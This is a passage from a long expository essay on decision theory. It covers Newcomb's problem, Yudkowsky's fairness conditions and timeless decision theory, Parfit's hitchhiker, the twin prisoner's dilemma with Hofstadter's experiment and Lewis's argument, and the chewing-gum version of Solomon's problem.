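He changes the prizes to make the loss harder to dismiss. Your daughter has a disease that is fatal in 90% of cases. The transparent box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may contain one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would then wish with all your power that the reasonable choice were to take only the opaque box.

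Rachel can answer that, by Monday, refusing the bill would have left her with an empty account and no thousand dollars, not with what Irene had. The same reasoning applies to the serum, because if the opaque box is empty, a parent who leaves the other box behind gives up the only medicine in the room. Yudkowsky himself says that his post is not a knockdown criticism of CDT. To make it one, he would have to explain when being poorer shows that you chose badly and when it doesn't.

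### When losing counts against a way of choosing

We can't always judge a choice by its outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad idea even for the person who wins. Yudkowsky therefore counts a loss against someone's rationality only if they do worse systematically and can foresee it. He recognizes that this is not enough, and explains why with a problem he calls the Alphabetical Box.

Box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose between the boxes alphabetically. If you take box A because you worked out that this would save her, she still dies, because you chose for the wrong reason. In a milder version, box A is opaque and contains a million dollars only if the Predictor expects you to choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically predictably do better than people who think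 about consequences, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky considers the problem unfair because the Predictor rewards a method of thinking.

He considers Newcomb's problem fair because the Predictor responds only to your choice. People who take one box have the same chance of finding the million whether they do so out of superstition or after years of study, and people who take both boxes do badly no matter how good their argument is.

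Yudkowsky makes this precise by looking at a problem's mechanism, the complete procedure that determines what each person gets. The mechanism may include chance events.

- A problem is action-determined if no step of its mechanism mentions anything about the person except acts they have already performed.
- A problem is decision-determined if no step of its mechanism mentions anything about the person except their decision-type, which is the choice they make in some decision they face earlier or later in the problem.

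Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since we can replace "the act she performed" with "the choice she makes". The reverse is not true. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses your decision-type twice, once when the Predictor fills the opaque box at, say, 7 a.m., and again when you take your boxes at 8 a.m. At 7 a.m. you have not yet acted, so the problem is not action-determined. (Your decision-type is what you finally do, so you can't fool the Predictor by resolving to take one box and then changing your mind.)

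| | What your payoff depends on | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a ticket in an honest lottery | What you have bought, and chance | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Which choice you make, and chance | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem as Nozick first stated it | Which choice you make, and whether you toss a coin to make it | No | No |
| The Alphabetical Box | How you reason | No | No |

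Nozick's original version fails the test because his Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by chance. Suppose two people take only the opaque box, one after thinking about it and the other because a coin landed heads. They make the same choice, but the person who tossed the coin should expect nothing. Yudkowsky therefore assumes either that you have no coin or that the Predictor can foresee how it will land.

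A record of past results can't show that a problem is decision-determined, because that depends on the mechanism that produces the results. Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was sick for a month. The outcome could still depend on genotype as well as choice. Vaccine B might make people with one genotype sick for a month and people with another sick for only a day, and by coincidence nobody with the second genotype has ever tried it. If people with the second genotype know all this, they are foolish to take vaccine A, despite the record.

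### An agent built to win

Yudkowsky then describes Gloria, an agent who gets the best possible average result in every decision-determined problem whose mechanism she knows. For each decision-type d, she calculates

EU(d) = Σ u(x) · p(x | mechanism, d)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the probability is the one that the mechanism gives to x for anybody of type d. She then makes the choice with the highest total. In Newcomb's problem, the type that takes one box has the higher total, so she takes one.

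It follows from the definition that nobody can do better than Gloria on average. Everyone who faces the problem has some decision-type, everyone of the same type faces the same odds, and Gloria has chosen the type with the best odds. Likewise, nobody can do better than followers of CDT in action-determined problems. Gloria makes the same choices as they do in those problems, so she loses nothing there.

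Randy, a follower of CDT, watches Gloria and shouts that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. He may suspect that she thinks her choice can change the past, but Yudkowsky replies that she need not believe this. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem, lists what each type receives, and picks the best.

Yudkowsky compares Randy's mistake in Newcomb's problem to a mistake about two buttons. The brown button pays Randy $1,000 and the orange button pays him $10,000, but the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but leaves it out of his deliberations, he will press the orange button and lose the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky thinks that two-boxers likewise leave out something that depends on the sort of choice they make. A causal theorist will not accept the comparison, because pressing the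 orange button cancels the deposit, whereas taking the transparent box has no effect on the million.

Gloria needs a complete description of the problem and has no answer when the problem is not decision-determined, so she is not a theory of choice. Yudkowsky uses her to show what a general theory would have to do in decision-determined problems, and he intends TDT to be that theory.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

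A causal theorist can object that the setup is very artificial. People make decisions to bring things about, so if a strange being awards prizes for some other feature of the process, it is no surprise that people who decide in odd ways win them. Yudkowsky's best answer is a case he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver nearby stops, and you promise him a reward if he takes you home. You have no money with you, so you can't pay him until you get there. You are a hopeless liar, and he can tell from your face and voice whether you will keep your promise. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. If he thinks you will pay with probability p, he expects to gain 100p − 20 dollars by rescuing you, so if he cares only about money, he will do it when p is more than 20%.

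If you follow CDT, you would not pay once you were home, because paying would cost you $100 and get you nothing. You know this in the desert, and the driver sees it in your face and leaves without you. You would do no better with EDT, because once home you would already know that he rescued you, so paying would not be evidence of anything you still care about. Someone who would keep the promise gets a ride home and pays $100.

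The driver isn't rewarding irrationality, and he may not think about rationality at all. Yudkowsky suggests that the driver could regard stranded people as boxes, some of which produce $100 when he carries them out of the desert, while others produce nothing. Boxes are heavy, so he takes only the ones that produce money.

The driver does not have to be a good judge of character either. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, and he rescues 51% of the people who would pay and 50% of the people who wouldn't. Being someone who would pay raises your chance of rescue by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000. It costs you $51 on average, because you pay $100 in 51% of cases. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no level of accuracy below which CDT becomes safe, although the difference can become very small.

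Causal theorists can explain much of ordinary honesty. If the driver judges people only by their reputation, a follower of CDT has a good reason to pay, because paying today makes future help more likely. The two approaches differ only when other people can also tell something about you that your past acts don't reveal. Yudkowsky thinks they nearly always can, and imagines that the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions.

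But Yudkowsky concedes that the realistic version fails his own test. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. What happens to them depends on more than their choice, so the argument from Gloria applies only if the driver is an ideal predictor. Even then, someone whom the driver leaves in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay, and Yudkowsky's definition covers only decisions that people actually face. The hitchhiker's problem is therefore decision-determined only if the definition also covers decisions that people would make if they faced them.

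### A million dollars in plain view

Gibbard and Harper thought the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument proved too much. They imagined an experiment in which you open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 from the other box. A million people have taken part. Most found the first box empty and took the $1,000. One percent, or 10,000 people, found a million dollars, and only 100 of these took the $1,000 as well. The other 9,900 left it behind, explaining that if they were the sort of people who would take it, they would not be millionaires.

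Under both CDT and EDT, you should take the $1,000 once you can see the million. But the people who leave the $1,000 behind are the ones who get rich. If getting rich shows that one-boxers choose well in the original problem, it should also show that these people do. Gibbard and Harper found that conclusion absurd and inferred that the argument must be flawed.

This is awkward for followers of EDT, who like to point out that two-boxers end up with less money. Greene notes that in this version, followers of EDT end up poor too. Wells considers a variant in which you can pay to choose without looking, and calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 to do so.

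Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that you should leave the $1,000 behind, which Gibbard and Harper find absurd. He thinks the choice seems foolish only to someone already judging it by CDT or EDT. If we reject every new theory that disagrees with our present one about a particular choice, we can never discover that our present theory is wrong.

He illustrates this with Abby, whose brain has a fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. The choice feels to her like the only sensible one, even when she takes an "eight percent chance of winning $100" over a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000". Abby can still discover the fault if she ignores how each choice feels and compares the outcomes for people who choose as she does with the outcomes for people who don't.

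Abby shows that a choice can seem absurd and still be right, but she is a poor model for someone looking at a visible million, because everyone can see that her mistake costs her money. The other gamble would have given her a much better chance of a much larger prize, whereas any of the 100 people who took the extra $1,000 would have been $1,000 poorer if they had left it. The case for leaving it must rest on what happens to people who are disposed to leave it, and Gibbard and Harper doubt that this is relevant once the money is on the table.

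### Whether everyone had the same opportunities

Wells defends two-boxers with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the million is in the opaque box only if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes far richer than Green, but the best explanation is her eye color. Blue throws away $1,000 every month, while Green does as well as she can.

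Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor scans people's brains for a property, E, that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. One-boxers then get rich because people with E usually find a full box. By the time you choose, you have no more control over whether you had E yesterday than over the color of your eyes. We can judge how well people choose by their wealth only if they had the same opportunities, and here they did not.

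Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) also includes a two-boxer reply that we should look at a different quantity. His character Chloe concludes that the sign of rational choice is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have.

A one-boxer can reply that Green's eyes would stay green if she changed her mind about how to choose, whereas a change of mind before the scan could change what the Predictor finds in her brain. This real difference is why Bluecomb fails Yudkowsky's test. But the scan is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because a Predictor that relies on E relies on something other than the person's decision-type. It will treat two one-boxers differently if only one of them has E. A Predictor strictly passes the test only if its mistakes depend on nothing about you except your choice, and a real forecaster would have to work from traits like E.

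Wells thinks arguments from riches work when everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructs such a case against EDT. A box contains either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Nobody has any reason to pay, since taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average and paying for it loses $2,000 on average.

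Wells then adds a light. After the coin toss, a predictor foresees whether you will pay for the box. If the box contains the check and she foresees that you will take it for free, she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she foresees that you will pay, she turns the light off. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. You can look at the light before you choose, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

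Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong and that a follower of EDT sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw that, and the light can be on only if the box contains the check. Paying is therefore conclusive evidence that she will gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that she will lose $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667, so she pays in this case too.

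She can foresee this and doesn't want to end up paying for the box, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The follower of EDT can't blame her loss on worse opportunities, because a fair coin determined what was in everyone's box. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to her case, since it concerned a reward for a single choice and she goes wrong over a sequence of two.

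Wells gives up EDT because of this case, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view. Gloria would look at the light and take the box for free, because no other plan has a higher average payoff, and she would make the same $1,000 as the follower of CDT. CDT can also lead its followers to lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which someone who follows CDT voluntarily loses money on average, and extends it to a series of choices that forms a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. Rachel could say that the million was never hers to take, but that excuse is less convincing from someone who could have kept their money by declining an offer.

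### Acts or ways of choosing

The disagreement over fairness partly depends on what we are trying to assess. Greene compares decision theorists to scientists who test medicines. A scientist has to decide which factor to vary and which to hold fixed, and Newcomb's problem has two factors that could be varied.

We could vary the act while holding fixed everything it does not cause, including the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes would then always leave people $1,000 better off than taking one. Or we could vary the decision theory that people follow, giving some a theory that tells them to take one box and others a theory that tells them to take both, before the Predictor examines them. People with the one-boxing theory would usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks that someone can favor one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning.

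Greene's own fairness condition is close to Yudkowsky's. He says that in a fair test, the rewards must not depend essentially on which theory a person follows. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would not count against the treatment. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the Predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their theory. Greene therefore denies that the Predictor rewards people *for* being irrational. He thinks two-boxers should accept that rational people, as two-boxers understand rationality, end up worse off.

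But a problem can be a fair test of theories without being a fair test of acts. Yudkowsky's condition guarantees that people who make the same choice face the same odds, but not that people who make different choices had the same money in front of them. Someone who thinks that rationality is about acts can therefore agree that Newcomb's problem is decision-determined and still call it unfair to two-boxers. Yudkowsky recognizes that a causal theorist will call only action-determined problems fair, and he does not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational. He claims instead that a follower of CDT who expects to face such problems would wish to be like Gloria, a kind of wish Rachel had already admitted to, and so lacks what he calls reflective consistency.

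Greene gives a reason to assess theories and not just acts. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can prevent people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Among people with the same goals, abilities, information and luck, we would expect the most rational to do best. A two-boxer can reply that people have not had the same luck if the predictor made different predictions about them.

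Greene's causal version of the argument works only if the person could have adopted their theory before the Predictor made its forecast. If the forecast came before they were born, adopting a different theory would not put any money in the box, and Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced the person, not how well the person decides. Gloria would still take one box, because the date of the forecast makes no difference to her, so her choice in that case needs a different defense.

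## Cooperation between two agents who reason alike

The twin prisoner's dilemma has no Predictor handing out rewards in advance, so two-boxers can't complain, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that people are being rewarded for choosing badly. Both players face the same payoff table, and their points depend only on their two choices. Yet two copies who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

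### The standard case for defecting

Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting when people play the game only once.

- Defecting guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating could leave you with nothing. (Game theorists call the choice with the best worst case the maximin strategy.)
- Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices where neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. If both cooperate, either of them could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting.
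- Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, because it pays more whatever the other player does.

Howard considers dominance the most powerful of these, and it also assumes the least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that you only need to know your own payoffs to use it. You don't need to know what the other player wants or whether they are rational.

The equilibrium argument was controversial from the start. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have seen their puzzle as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

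### The symmetry argument

The argument for cooperating starts from the fact that the two players are in the same position.

1. Both players are rational and face the same problem.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it gives the same answer to everyone who reasons correctly.
3. Both players will therefore make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each.
4. Each player prefers 3 points to 1.

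Therefore, each player should cooperate.

Binmore, in a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, calls this argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits the psychologist Anatol Rapoport with inventing it. Rapoport also entered Tit for Tat in Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated game. Tit for Tat cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. This gives the opponent a reason to cooperate now to avoid losing points later, whereas the symmetry argument is meant for players who won't play each other again.

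The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed the argument in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on without end. Superrational players in a symmetric game expect to choose alike, so they ask which choice would be best for each of them if everyone made it.

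The players might also consider leaving the choice to chance. If both cooperate with probability p, each can expect

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

points. This rises from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

In other games, the best common policy does involve chance. Hofstadter imagined an oil trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't communicate. The money goes to whoever sends a telegram asking for it, but only if exactly one person does. Nobody wins if all twenty send telegrams or if none do. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number came up. Each would then have just under a 2% chance of winning.

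### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends, with *Scientific American* providing the money. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. With the usual payoffs in dollars, each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get $95 and everyone else $54.

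In his letter, he told them to try to get as much money as possible for themselves rather than beat the others, and not to consult anyone. He told them they were all about equally bright. They had to phone him with their answer on the day the letter arrived and, if possible, explain it. In a postscript, he asked them to imagine that all the others had sent in their answers a week earlier, which makes the choice look much like Newcomb's problem.

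Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. Each defector received 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator received 5 × $3 = $15.

Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate, and the cooperators' reasons disappointed him too. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Among the defectors, Sidney Nagel lost sleep over his choice but could find no justification for cooperating, since what he did would not affect anyone else. Martin Gardner, whose column had made Newcomb's problem famous, said the dilemma was like Newcomb's paradox and defected with regret.

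Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everyone else was thinking the same thoughts, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then worked out what he would earn against six or seven cooperators, and defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had modeled the others on himself until the last step, then calculated as if nobody else would make the same calculation.

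The experiment is little evidence of how superrational players would behave, because hardly anyone in it reasoned that way. Hofstadter wished he had included a paragraph stressing that all the players were rational and should rely on reasoning alone. The experiment does show that it is dangerous to assume clever people will find the symmetry argument convincing. If one of the six cooperators had defected and nobody else had changed their answer, that person would have received 5 × $5 + 14 × $1 = $39 instead of $15.

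Even a little doubt about the other players can matter a great deal. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who didn't push get nothing. Hofstadter said that of course he would not push, but Wolf said he would. If each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, you make more money on average by pushing. Hofstadter used the term "reverberant doubt" for what happens when you notice yourself wavering slightly, infer that everyone else is wavering, and therefore waver more.

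### Envelopes on the table

Hofstadter used an example from arithmetic to answer the objection that you might as well defect, since the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes and nothing you do can change them. Suppose the envelopes contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You have hurriedly worked out 49, but before sealing your own envelope you check the sum and get 39. You now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes, even though their contents haven't changed. In the same way, if you come to see that cooperating is the rational choice, you should conclude that the other rational players have already seen this.

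This is a good answer to the objection that the symmetry argument requires telepathy or backward causation. But it is a better argument that the players will choose alike than that they should cooperate. Suppose someone promises two schoolchildren a prize if they both write 49 as the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each child knows that the other will get the same answer if they both calculate correctly, but the prize doesn't make 49 correct. Similarly, a defender of defection can say that defection is the correct answer, that both rational players will find it, and that, unfortunately, they would have been better off if cooperation had been correct.

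Hofstadter could reply that the right choice, unlike the right answer to a sum, depends on what you would get by making it. But this brings back the dispute between EDT and CDT, now over whether the other player's matching cooperation counts as part of what you would get by cooperating.

### Lewis's argument that the two problems are the same

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued for the stronger claim that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and that any other differences between the two problems are inessential.

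To show this, he changed the payoffs. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or leave it. If one prisoner leaves the thousand, the other receives an opaque box containing $1,000,000. If both leave the thousand, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since each prisoner gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both take it than if both leave it.

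| Newcomb's problem | The prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | You cooperate by leaving your thousand |
| You take both boxes | You defect by taking your thousand |
| The Predictor foresees one-boxing, so you get the million | The other prisoner leaves their thousand, so you get the million |
| The Predictor foresees two-boxing, so you don't get the million | The other prisoner takes their thousand, so you don't get the million |

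In both problems, you can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and you may also receive a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you receive the million. The only apparent difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis removes this difference in four steps.

1. The prediction does not have to come before your choice. What matters is that your choice doesn't affect it, and an early prediction is only one way to make sure of that.
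2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that your million depends on some process whose result could justify a prediction about you, even if a machine pays out the money and nobody forms any belief about what you will do.
3. One such process is to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see whether it takes its thousand.
4. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation as you, such as your fellow prisoner.

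Lewis points out that EDT and CDT can disagree even if your fellow prisoner is a poor replica of you. He averages the probability that the process is right about you if you take the thousand and the probability that it is right if you leave it. If utility is proportional to money, the two theories disagree whenever this average is above 50.05%, the same cutoff as for a Predictor.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepted that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems but denied that all are. Part of his disagreement with Lewis may be about what to call a Newcomb problem. Lewis agreed that if two prisoners are too different, or are both likely to choose at random, they should defect under every theory. He thought we could still call this a version of Newcomb's problem, although it is no longer a puzzle.

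### Taking one box but defecting

Some people want to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This can be consistent if they are more confident that the Predictor is accurate than that the other player reasons as they do. A person who thinks the Predictor is right 90% of the time but knows nothing about the other prisoner has no evidential reason to cooperate.

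Taking one box in Newcomb's problem but defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is much harder to justify when the other player's choice matches yours as reliably as the Predictor forecasts it. According to Lewis, people take one box because they believe, correctly, that those who leave the thousand will probably get the million. Prisoners whose partners think as they do can cooperate for the same reason, since those who cooperate will probably have partners who cooperate too. Lewis calls the views of the one-boxer and the cooperator "one opinion in two guises". He says the same of two-boxing and defecting, both of which he favored. He would defect even if he and his partner were certain to decide alike, because his choice would not affect his partner's.

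Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had underestimated the force of some of his own points. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, where an exact double of him throws a stone whenever he does. If he wanted a bird killed in the other half, he would only have to throw a stone the right way in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and admitted that it isn't true causation, but he considered it just as good for ensuring that something happens. Lewis would not have accepted that this gives you a reason to act, since he had already considered the case where both prisoners are certain to choose alike and still defected.

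A one-boxer who defects could also argue that the Predictor studied them and the other prisoner didn't. Lewis treats this difference as inessential, and it makes no difference under EDT or CDT if the probabilities are the same. Only a theory in which it matters why a prediction or choice matches yours could treat the two cases differently for this reason.

### The fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore thinks the symmetry argument is a mistake, which he calls the "fallacy of the twins" in *Game Theory* (2007). In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose independently, so there are four possible outcomes. The symmetry argument depends on the assumption that Bob will do whatever Alice does, which removes two of them. If that were true, there would be only one player, and the analysis would be correct for a different game, not the prisoner's dilemma.

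Binmore also thinks that the players' rationality can't justify the assumption. If Bob is rational and the rational choice is to defect, he will defect even if Alice irrationally cooperates, so Alice can't assume that he would match whatever choice she made.

Binmore thinks the argument for cooperation still fails if the players will only probably make the same choice. He argues that any correlation between their choices means they aren't choosing independently, so they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. He compares the argument to a popular reason for voting, which is that your vote counts because thousands of others think as you do, so you are in effect deciding for all of them. He replies that these people won't change their minds about voting if you stay home and watch television. In a later essay, *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he still calls the analysis of the game trivial and asks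 why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious.

This is partly a dispute about a name. If a prisoner's dilemma requires independent choices by definition, then two copies in separate rooms are not playing one. But each copy still has to press one of two buttons, and renaming the game does not settle which one it should press.

The word "independently" is also ambiguous, because the copies' choices are causally independent but not probabilistically independent. The payoff table does not require the players to believe that their choices are uncorrelated, so the dominance argument still depends on the disputed premise that causal independence is enough to justify it.

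A guaranteed match doesn't show that the players have no choice. Before you finish thinking, you don't know what you will do, and you can compare the options and act on the result. Your copy can do the same. If you ended up cooperating, an exact copy would have gone through the same thoughts and cooperated too. The unequal outcomes are impossible because the two of you reason identically.

Binmore's point about rationality is harder to answer. If you know only that Bob is rational, you can't use the symmetry argument to find out what is rational without assuming that he would match you even if you were wrong. An exact copy of you would match you even then. Lewis notes in a footnote that partners can be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. The argument is therefore stronger when it relies on two people thinking alike than when it relies only on both being rational.

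### When the match is imperfect

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, you get 3 points when the two of you match and nothing when you don't. If you defect, you get 1 point when you match and 5 when you don't. The conditional expected utilities are

Cooperate: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

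If p is the probability that the players match, cooperating is better under EDT when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p is more than 5/7 (about 71.4%). If they match 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 points and defecting 2.6. If they match 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

This cutoff is much higher than Lewis's 50.05% because the stakes are different. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and S the payoff for cooperating alone. Under EDT, you should cooperate when

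p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the two agents choose alike is above 5 / (5 + 2). With Lewis's payoffs, the threshold is 1,001,000 / (1,001,000 + 999,000), or 0.5005. In his version, mutual cooperation pays each agent almost a million dollars more than mutual defection, so even slight evidence that the agents will choose alike is enough to favor cooperation.

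As with the Predictor's accuracy, the cutoff holds only if p is the same for both choices. Suppose 95% of people defect no matter who they play. Two strangers will then match 90.5% of the time, far above 5/7, but defecting is still the better choice. The other player has a 5% chance of cooperating whatever you do, so cooperating is worth 0.15 points and defecting 1.2. In general, if the other player cooperates with probability a when you cooperate and with probability b when you defect, cooperating has the higher value under EDT only when 3a > 1 + 4b.

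None of this explains why the players match. The other player might be following the same reasoning as you, might have grown up with the same habits, or might have some trait that often goes with your choice but has nothing to do with how either of you decided. Schmidt-Petri argues that matching shouldn't surprise us, because two people who want to maximize their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike. But they would also behave alike if both always defected. If the probabilities are the same, EDT gives the same answer whatever the reason for the match, while CDT ignores the match in every case. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a way to make superrationality precise, and he claims only that it can lead to mutual cooperation under certain circumstances.

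### People who cooperate only while they don't know

In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma depend on knowing what the other player has done. Eighty Princeton undergraduates played 40 different rounds on a computer for money, and the researchers told them they would face a different student each time. Several of the rounds were prisoner's dilemmas. In a typical one, players earned 75 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 85 and the cooperator 25.

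Each dilemma appeared three times, mixed in with other games. The students chose once without knowing the other player's move, once after learning that the other player had cooperated, and once after learning that the other player had defected.

| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

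If students who didn't know the other player's move had considered what they would do in each case, they should have cooperated between 3% and 16% of the time. They cooperated at more than twice the higher rate. In about a quarter of the sets of three games, the same student defected when told the other player had defected, defected when told the other player had cooperated, and cooperated when the move was unknown.

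Ordinary kindness doesn't explain this pattern well. Someone who wanted to return a favor should have been most willing to cooperate after learning that the other player had cooperated, but most students who learned this defected.

Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem at the end of a session. One box contained $20, and the other contained either $250 or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from their earlier choices. Sixty-five percent took only the uncertain box. The researchers suggested that people often act as if their choice could influence something already settled, even though they don't really believe it can. They called this "quasi-magical thinking".

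A follower of EDT would see the results differently. Your own choice may be evidence about the other player's move, but only while you don't know that move. A person could therefore sensibly cooperate when the move is unknown and defect once it is known, whichever move it was, just as a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box but would take both after looking inside. With these payoffs, cooperating makes sense for such a person only if they think the probability that the two moves will match is more than 4/7, or about 57%.

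That would be optimistic about a stranger. If 37% of the other students cooperate whatever you do, cooperating earns 43.5 points on average and defecting earns about 50.4. But the students didn't know that figure, and their own inclination was some evidence of what people like them would do. The experiment didn't measure how strong they thought this evidence was, so we can't tell whether the cooperators were reasoning well from a belief about similarity or hadn't thought through the two cases.

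The numbers also don't show which choice is rational, because they fit two explanations. A two-boxer can say that the 37% made an error and corrected it as soon as they learned the other player's move. A one-boxer can say that they responded to a real connection between the players, which disappeared when they learned that move.

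## Why correlation alone misleads, and what precommitment shows

Someone who takes one box and cooperates with a copy of herself makes the choices that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. But many one-boxers reject EDT, because it can advise against a helpful act when that act is evidence of something bad.

### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary medical study. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

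| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the risk for people with the CGTA gene and for people without it. A test-tube experiment suggests that this is because saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. Chewers still die more often than non-chewers because CGTA makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them want gum.

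The 90% and 10% can't be averages of the rates in the table. Whatever share of chewers have the gene, their death rate must be between 8% and 89%, and the rate for abstainers must be between 11% and 99%. Suppose instead that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers have CGTA. The overall death rates are then

Chewers: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%

Abstainers: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15%

Under EDT, you should avoid gum, because your chance of dying is 85% given that you chew and 15% given that you don't. Under CDT, you should chew. If q is your credence that you have the gene, chewing lowers your risk by 10q + 3(1 − q) percentage points, which is at least 3 points whatever q is. Your decision to chew would give a friend reason to worry that you have the gene, but stopping you would only raise your risk.

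Philosophers call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after a story by Gibbard and Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this often face revolts, but only because they tend to lack charisma, and their ignoble bearing provokes the revolts. In a more familiar version, a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that version because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to answer from what they know about the world instead of the story.

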